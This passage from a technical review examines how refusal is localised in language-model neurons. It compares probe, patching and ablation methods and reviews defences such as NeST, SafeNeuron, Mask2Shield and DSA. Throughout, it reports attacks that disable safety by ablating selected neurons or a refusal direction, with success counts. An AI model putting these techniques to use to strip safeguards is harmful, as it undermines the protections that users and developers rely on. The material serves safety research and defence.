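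Another method scores individual weights to find those that are important when the model refuses harmful requests but not when it follows ordinary instructions. In a comparison at the same level of general ability, removing these weights consistently weakened refusal more than removing the attention heads with the most accurate probes. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring method, though. A whole attention head is much larger than a single weight and probably does other jobs as well, so removing heads might have weakened refusal less even if they had been ranked perfectly.

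Chen and colleagues avoided probes and looked for neurons whose behaviour changes with safety training. They took two versions of a model, one from before preference training on harmlessness and one from after it, and ran both on the same prompts and replies. A neuron's change score is the root mean square of the difference between its activations in the two versions, over all the tokens of the reply:

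$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(a_{i,t}^{\text{before}} - a_{i,t}^{\text{after}}\right)^2}.$$

The comparison makes sense only if neuron $i$ has the same function in both versions. Chen and colleagues therefore used a training method that only rescales the activations and leaves the original weights unchanged.

The causal test copies neuron activations from the safer, trained version of the model into the other version. It repeats the copying for every token the model generates, because a refusal is more than its first word. Copying about 20,000 neurons, between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total, recovered over 90% of the trained version's safety score. Copying the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. Repeating the training with five different random seeds produced lists of selected neurons that overlapped by more than 95%.

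Chen and colleagues' list is more than 200 times as long as Li and colleagues' average of 88 neurons. The two results are compatible because the tests use different selection criteria. Chen and colleagues added neurons until the safe behaviour returned, so their list can include thousands with small effects. Li and colleagues kept only neurons that each had a detectable effect, and many refusals remained after they ablated all of them.

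The neurons Chen and colleagues identified are also not specific to safety. About 15,000 of them had high change scores when the researchers trained the model to be helpful. Copying those neurons' activations from the helpful version into the safe version made the safe version more helpful but less safe. The model seems to use many of the same neurons for safety and helpfulness, at different levels of activation.

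### Scoring what a neuron writes

A probe doesn't measure what a neuron adds to the residual stream, so it can't distinguish a neuron that pushes the model towards refusing from one with identical activations and no effect on the reply.

The neuron's row of $W_{\text{down}}$ contains the missing information. Liu and colleagues define a direction $d$ as the average output vector for a few refusal words minus the average for a few compliance words. The score of neuron $n$ is

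$$I_n = (d \cdot w_n)\,\Delta a_n,$$

where $w_n$ is its row of $W_{\text{down}}$ and $\Delta a_n$ is the change in its activation between a prompt and an altered version of it. Suppose neuron A's activation changes by 5 and its row has a product of 0.01 with $d$, while neuron B's activation changes by 0.5 and its product is 0.4. A scores 0.05 and B scores 0.2. A ranking by activation would put A far ahead, although B has four times the direct effect on the choice of words.

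Including the row helped in practice. When Liu and colleagues ranked neurons only by the size of the change in activation, ablating the top 50 had less effect than ablating the top 10, because some of the extra neurons pushed in the opposite direction.

The score still misses indirect effects. Chen and colleagues found that their top neurons most directly promote food words, conjunctions and closing brackets, and nothing related to safety. If these neurons help the model refuse, they presumably do so through later layers, and a score based on refusal words would rank them low. The ranking also depends on the refusal word chosen. When Liu and colleagues used a different one, only 30% of the top 50 neurons stayed the same.

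*From Detection to Refusal* takes its direction from the residual stream instead, by comparing the model's replies to paired harmful and harmless prompts. In six models, ablating the highest-scoring 1% to 3% of feed-forward neurons sharply reduced the refusal signal from later attention heads. Ablating random neurons barely changed it, but these were drawn from the whole network, so the choice of layers may explain some of the difference. In the reverse test, multiplying the output of the top 1% by 1.5 raised the average rate of safe replies under one kind of jailbreak from 42% to 72%.

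A probe can also supply the direction. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, train a probe on the final layer's residual stream to tell safe replies from unsafe ones. They rank neurons by how closely each neuron's output vector aligns with the probe's direction, whether it points the same way or the opposite way. Changing the top-ranked neurons, fewer than 0.5% of the total, accounted for over 80% of the worst-case rise in the model's preference-training loss, far more than changing the same number of random neurons. But this loss doesn't measure how often the model refuses. The ranking also ignores activations, so a neuron that almost never fires could rank near the top.

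### Detecting, steering and removing

The gap between prediction and cause also appears when a researcher uses a whole probe direction and never selects neurons. In a small independent experiment in 2026, one researcher took directions for refusal and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from models in four families, and put them to three uses:

- Detecting means predicting the behaviour from how far the activations point along the direction.
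- Steering means pushing the activations along the direction to change the behaviour.
- Removing means deleting the part of the activations that lies along the direction, to see whether the behaviour depends on it.

Steering worked in every case and detection in nearly all of them, but removal often failed. In Gemma 2, removing a refusal direction based on the difference in average activations increased refusals by 3 points, while removing the direction from a logistic regression reduced them. For sycophancy in Llama 3, removal worked only with the direction based on the difference in averages. In Mistral, removing that type of direction failed for refusal, and removing the logistic regression direction failed at three of four checkpoints.

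The experimenter thinks the failed directions mostly captured something that accompanies the behaviour, such as formality. After the experimenter corrected the Gemma direction for the largest source of variation within each group of prompts, removing the corrected direction cut refusals by 17 points.

Steering is therefore weak evidence that a model uses a direction, because a large enough change in activations can alter behaviour even along a direction the model does not normally use. Raising the activations of selected neurons is weak evidence for the same reason. However, the experiment covered only a few combinations of model and behaviour. Also, if removing a direction leaves behaviour unchanged, the model may still normally use it, since later layers may rebuild the missing signal.

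### What each test costs

Causal tests are rarer than probes partly because they take more computation. The table compares the approximate number of forward passes (each one run of the model on one prompt) that several procedures need, assuming the causal tests measure only the first token of the reply.

| Procedure | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Collecting activations for a probe, 1,500 prompts | 1,500 |
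| Liu and colleagues' score | 2 per prompt, plus about 150 to check the result |
| Ablating one complete list and 20 random lists, 250 prompts | 5,500 |
| One round of Li and colleagues' test, 800 neurons and 250 prompts | 200,000 |
| The same test on a million neurons | 250 million |

*Tripwire* reports that selecting neurons with probes took 31 to 44 seconds per model and its own statistical tests took 79 to 92 seconds. Neither procedure intervenes on the model. Liu and colleagues' whole pipeline, which includes ablation and patching, runs in under ten minutes on a 4-billion-parameter model.

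Judging whole replies takes more compute because the model needs another pass for every token it writes, although these passes are shorter. Chen and colleagues' method needs two passes per token, one for each version of the model. It also needs a version from before safety training, which developers don't always release.

Testing every candidate in Li and colleagues' study would have taken nearly three times as many passes per round, which explains the limit of 500. A researcher who only wants to know whether a list as a whole matters can ablate it and 20 random lists from the same layers. This takes 5,500 passes, about 1/36 as many as one of Li and colleagues' rounds. If the selected list were itself random, it would have a 1 in 21 chance, or just under 5%, of reducing refusals more than all 20 random lists.

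That result wouldn't show which neurons on the list are responsible. Splitting the list and testing each half could narrow the search, unless either half can produce refusal without the other, in which case both would look unimportant.

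## What a wrong selection costs

A list of selected neurons can include neurons that have no effect on refusal or leave out neurons that do. How much these errors matter depends on how the developer uses the list. Training only the listed neurons can work even if the list is poor, but ablating them during training gives little protection unless the list contains the neurons that affect refusal.

### Training only the selected neurons

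In NeST, Behrouzi and colleagues sort the selected neurons of each projection into groups that respond to similar prompts, and give each group one trainable vector. If neuron $i$ belongs to group $c(i)$, its column of the weight matrix becomes

$$W'_{:,i} = W_{:,i} + u_{c(i)}.$$

The training set has about 20,000 examples, half of them direct harmful requests paired with refusals and half reasoning questions paired with helpful answers. The test set has 1,000 jailbreak prompts that don't appear in training.

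The table gives average attack success on ten text models, as scored by two automated judges. SN-Tune, Zhao and colleagues' method, trains the neurons that their own selector returns.

| Method | Trained parameters (millions) | Main judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 44.5% | 17.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 7,616.5 | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| Rank-one LoRA | 4.1 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| SN-Tune | 115.8 | 50.4% | 11.2% |
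| NeST | 0.4 | 1.1% | 3.9% |

NeST lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points on a mathematics benchmark, 4.9 on science questions and 3.7 on a test of general knowledge. The trained models refused 0.9% of 500 harmless prompts. However, those prompts came from Natural Reasoning, which also supplied the harmless training examples, so the result is weak evidence of how often the models would refuse harmless questions that sound alarming.

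These are good results for so few parameters, but they are weak evidence that the selected neurons caused refusal beforehand. If all the selected neurons in a projection form one group, the update adds the same number, $x \cdot u$, to each of them for a token with input vector $x$. Training can turn $u$ into a new harm detector whose output reaches the residual stream through the selected neurons.

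For example, a neuron's gate entry might usually be −4, so that the neuron contributes almost nothing. If $x \cdot u$ is 6 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, the gate entry rises to 2 on harmful prompts only. SiLU turns that into 1.76, so the neuron becomes active and helps the model refuse, although it had no part in refusal before.

Behrouzi and colleagues tested this one-group version and found an average attack success rate of 1.5%, so one new vector per projection was nearly enough. They don't report any run with random neurons, whether or not matched by layer and number.

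The closest comparison is rank-one LoRA, which doesn't select neurons and still cut attack success by 83%. According to the second judge, it did almost as well as NeST. The one-group update is a special case of rank-one LoRA. It equals $u s^\top$, where $s$ is 1 for selected neurons and 0 for the rest, while LoRA learns both vectors. A lack of capacity therefore can't explain LoRA's worse result on the main measure. Restricting the update to a few neurons may make training work better, but random neurons might provide the same benefit.

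NeST may also save fewer parameters than the table shows. Rank-one LoRA on the gate and up projections of Llama 3.2 1B needs about 0.33 million parameters, but Behrouzi and colleagues list 3.3 million.

SN-Tune is another reason not to judge a list of neurons by the training result. It selects neurons by removing them and measuring what changes, which is closer to a causal test than a probe is. Yet the models it trained were slightly more vulnerable than the originals on the main measure. SN-Tune and the probe-based method train differently, so SN-Tune's list could be better despite its worse results.

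### Reading the threshold sweep

Behrouzi and colleagues also varied the z-score threshold for selecting neurons. Average attack success was 0.54% with a threshold of 2, 1.1% with the default of 3, and 3.7% with 4. They conclude that a strict threshold excludes neurons that matter for safety.

However, a looser threshold also lets more neurons carry the update, and they may form more groups, each with its own vector. A strict threshold can leave a projection with nothing to train. If the probe's weights followed a normal distribution, nearly two-thirds of projections with 14,336 channels would have no neuron above a threshold of 4.

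Another of their experiments shows that adding capacity can help even when the selected neurons stay the same. They kept the threshold at 3 but gave every selected neuron its own vector, which raised the average number of trained parameters from 0.4 million to 5.3 million. Attack success fell from 1.1% to 0.3%, a bigger improvement than they got by lowering the threshold to 2.

The difference between thresholds of 2 and 3 is also small, about six prompts in 1,000, and four of the ten models did slightly worse with the threshold of 2. The sweep does suggest that irrelevant neurons do little harm to NeST. Normally distributed noise would put 17 times as many neurons above 2 as above 3, yet attack success didn't rise on average.

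A fairer test would add random neurons from the same projections to the threshold-4 list until it was as long as the threshold-2 list. If attack success fell to about 0.5%, the number of neurons would matter more than which neurons they were.

### Freezing the selected neurons

SafeNeuron freezes the listed neurons during preference training. If the list contained only irrelevant neurons, the real safety neurons would stay trainable, and the method would work much like ordinary preference training. The benefit of the list is therefore how much SafeNeuron improves on preference training without freezing.

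*No Single Neuron of Failure* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports both for nine models, alongside the paper's own method, distributed safety alignment (DSA). The table shows how many of 313 harmful prompts got an unsafe answer after an attack that removes neurons, selecting them afresh in each trained model. The Mask2Shield column comes from Ying and colleagues.

| Model | No defence | Preference training | SafeNeuron | Mask2Shield | DSA |
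|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 248 | 175 | 137 | 2 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 252 | 203 | 151 | 4 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 279 | 245 | 183 | 35 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 270 | 255 | 56 | 44 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 210 | 131 | 114 | 4 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 176 | 22 | 20 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 221 | 142 | 54 | 1 | 7 |
| Gemma 7B | 62 | 23 | 23 | 30 | 11 |
| Phi-4 | 273 | 128 | 69 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 221 | 147 | 90 | 14 | 15 |

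Preference training alone reduced the average from 221 to 147, and freezing reduced it further, to 90. Freezing prevented 199 successful attacks on Qwen2.5 14B but made almost no difference to Llama 3.2 3B or Gemma 7B.

Gao and colleagues also tested SafeNeuron on three models, including Qwen2.5 7B. Attack success under neuron removal was 0.21 to 0.28 with SafeNeuron and 0.81 to 0.89 without a defence. They didn't test preference training without freezing, so their figures don't show how much the list contributed.

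Freezing neurons can also make a model worse at other tasks. Compared with ordinary preference training, SafeNeuron lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 5 points in Qwen2.5 3B and 7 points in Qwen2.5 7B. In the other seven models, accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points, and in some it rose slightly. The model may need to adapt some of the frozen neurons for other tasks.

Neither Xie and colleagues nor Ying and colleagues report testing SafeNeuron with random neurons frozen, so it's unclear how much of the benefit depends on freezing the right ones. With a completely wrong list of neurons, SafeNeuron would probably lose the benefit of freezing, about 57 prompts on average, but keep the benefit of preference training.

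### Ablating the selected neurons during training

Mask2Shield trains on pairs of prompts. For the harmful prompt, Ying and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero during the first 50 tokens and train the model to refuse anyway. For the harmless prompt, they leave every neuron active and train the model to match the original model's answer. The total loss is

$$L = 5\,L_{\text{refusal}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{KL}},$$

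where $L_{\text{refusal}}$ is the cross-entropy of the refusal under ablation and $L_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the harmless answer has moved from the original. Without the second term, the trained models used refusal phrases in 27 to 73 of 100 answers to mathematics problems, compared with none in the full method.

Across ten models, the number of successful neuron-removal attacks out of 313 fell from 80–279 before training to 1–44 afterward, even though the attack selected its neurons again after training.

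Small differences between the methods in the table may not mean much, because the two groups got different results even for undefended models. For the original Gemma 7B, Ying and colleagues report 210 successful attacks, while Xie and colleagues report 62. For Llama 3.2 3B, they report 236 and 176, respectively.

Unlike NeST, Mask2Shield has a random control. It showed a large effect of selection in Qwen2.5 1.5B, and the other two models gave similar results:

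| Model | No ablation | Random neurons | Selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 120 | 103 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 225 | 217 | 4 |

The random lists had as many neurons as the selected ones, but Ying and colleagues don't say whether they matched the lists by layer. Some of the selected lists' advantage could therefore come from ablating neurons in the right layers. The selected list may also work well because it resembles the attacker's. Both selection methods pick neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts, so training the model to refuse without one set helps it refuse without the other.

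Redundancy in refusal would explain why random lists fail. In the earlier example, any ten of 20 neurons are enough for a refusal. If the list includes 8 of the 20, the model can still refuse under ablation with the other 12, so the refusal loss stays low and training has little to correct. An attacker who later removes 15 of the 20 can still stop the refusals. If the list includes 12 of the 20, the ablated model no longer refuses, so training has to build another way to refuse. A list with many real safety neurons can therefore be almost as useless as a random one if it leaves out too many others.

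Ordinary dropout, which constantly changes the ablated neurons, might do better than a fixed random list. Xie and colleagues' experiments with DSA are relevant here. Their selector multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradient of the refusal loss instead of using a probe. The product estimates how much harder refusing would become without that neuron. Throughout training, they ablate the 8,000 highest-scoring neurons, about 1.5% of the product channels in Qwen2.5 7B. They also switch off a random 15% of the remaining neurons, redrawn for every token.

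Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B with both targeted ablation and dropout left 9 successful attacks, compared with 279 for the original model. Fine-tuning with only one of them, or with neither, left between 21 and 38, so most of the improvement didn't require a list of neurons. The list did help when combined with dropout, and Xie and colleagues report that selecting neurons by their score worked better than selecting them at random.

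This seems to conflict with Ying and colleagues' finding that training without ablation did little. The two groups used different models, data and training settings. Their results may differ because Ying and colleagues' short training, with a very low learning rate, left the original refusal mechanism mostly in place, so the model changed only when ablation forced it to. How much the list matters may therefore depend on how strongly the rest of the training changes the model.

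*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a defence may not need a list of neurons. It describes a training method that works on features, which are patterns of activity spread over many neurons. After this training, removing safety neurons reduced the model's accuracy on harmless tasks much more than it had before.

### When the test uses the wrong list

A wrong selection can also distort tests of these defences, because a neuron-removal attack needs a selector too. If the selector misses the neurons that the trained model relies on, the attack will fail and the defence will look better than it is.

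Ying and colleagues partly addressed this with a second attack that selects neurons differently and removes them in five rounds. On the AdvBench prompts, it succeeded at most 6% of the time against four models trained with Mask2Shield, compared with an average of 96% for undefended models.

They also removed growing shares of the highest-ranked neurons from a trained Llama 3.2 1B. Removing 5% produced 18 unsafe answers to the 313 prompts, while removing the same number of random neurons produced 2. The selector therefore still found neurons that mattered more than average, but removing them rarely restored harmful answers. About a third of the answers were unusable at 5%, and all of them were at 10%.

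Both attacks remove individual neurons, so neither would reveal a weakness that lies elsewhere. After DSA training, removing neurons from Qwen2.5 7B succeeded on only 9 of 313 prompts, but removing a refusal direction succeeded on 289, almost as many as the 299 in the original model. In Llama 3.2 3B, DSA did protect against removing the direction, reducing the number of successful prompts from 133 to 17. Spreading refusal over more neurons doesn't always prevent it from depending on a single direction.

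### Citing a list as the place where safety lies

Successful training doesn't prove that the selected neurons are where the model's safety is located. Researchers have disputed this kind of inference since at least 2023, when work on factual knowledge tested it directly. Other groups had located facts in particular layers and then edited those layers to check the location. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that edits could work better in layers other than those the location method had identified. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the edited part was necessary or the best place to intervene.

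Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the same inference for probes. They fitted a truthfulness probe to each of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca 7B and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

The selection looked right at first, because pushing each selected head's output along the difference between its averages for true and false answers made the model much more truthful than doing the same to random heads. The researchers then used preference training to find the best possible change to each set of heads. With these changes, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both did about as well as training the whole model. When the researchers tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were just as effective on their own, and none of those five had an accurate probe.

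The results for trained changes are more relevant to NeST because it also trains its changes. They make it plausible that NeST would work with random neurons, although Wang and Veitch studied neither refusal nor feed-forward neurons. The first result also shows that random controls can mislead. The selected heads beat random ones partly because the same activation statistics determined both the selection and the size and direction of the push.

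A short list of neurons can also leave out most of what safety training changed. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2025) studied direct preference optimisation in four models. Reduced activity in a few "toxic neurons", the earlier explanation for the drop in toxicity, accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the effect. The rest came from shifts spread over most of the feed-forward neurons.

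These mistakes matter most when someone relies on the list without further training. A developer might monitor only the listed neurons to detect weakening refusal, or freeze them before fine-tuning and assume that this protects refusal. If the list omits important neurons, refusal could fail without any visible change in the listed ones. Even freezing a much longer list doesn't guarantee that refusal will survive, since Llama 3.1 8B stopped refusing after fine-tuning with its first 18 layers frozen.

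A poor list of neurons probably harms NeST the least, because training can give the selected neurons a new role. SafeNeuron should still provide the benefit of preference training even with a poor list. Mask2Shield needs a list that covers enough of the neurons the model relies on, at least with its own training settings. Monitoring refusal, or claiming to have located it in the model, requires the most accurate list, and a good training result can't show that the list is accurate enough.
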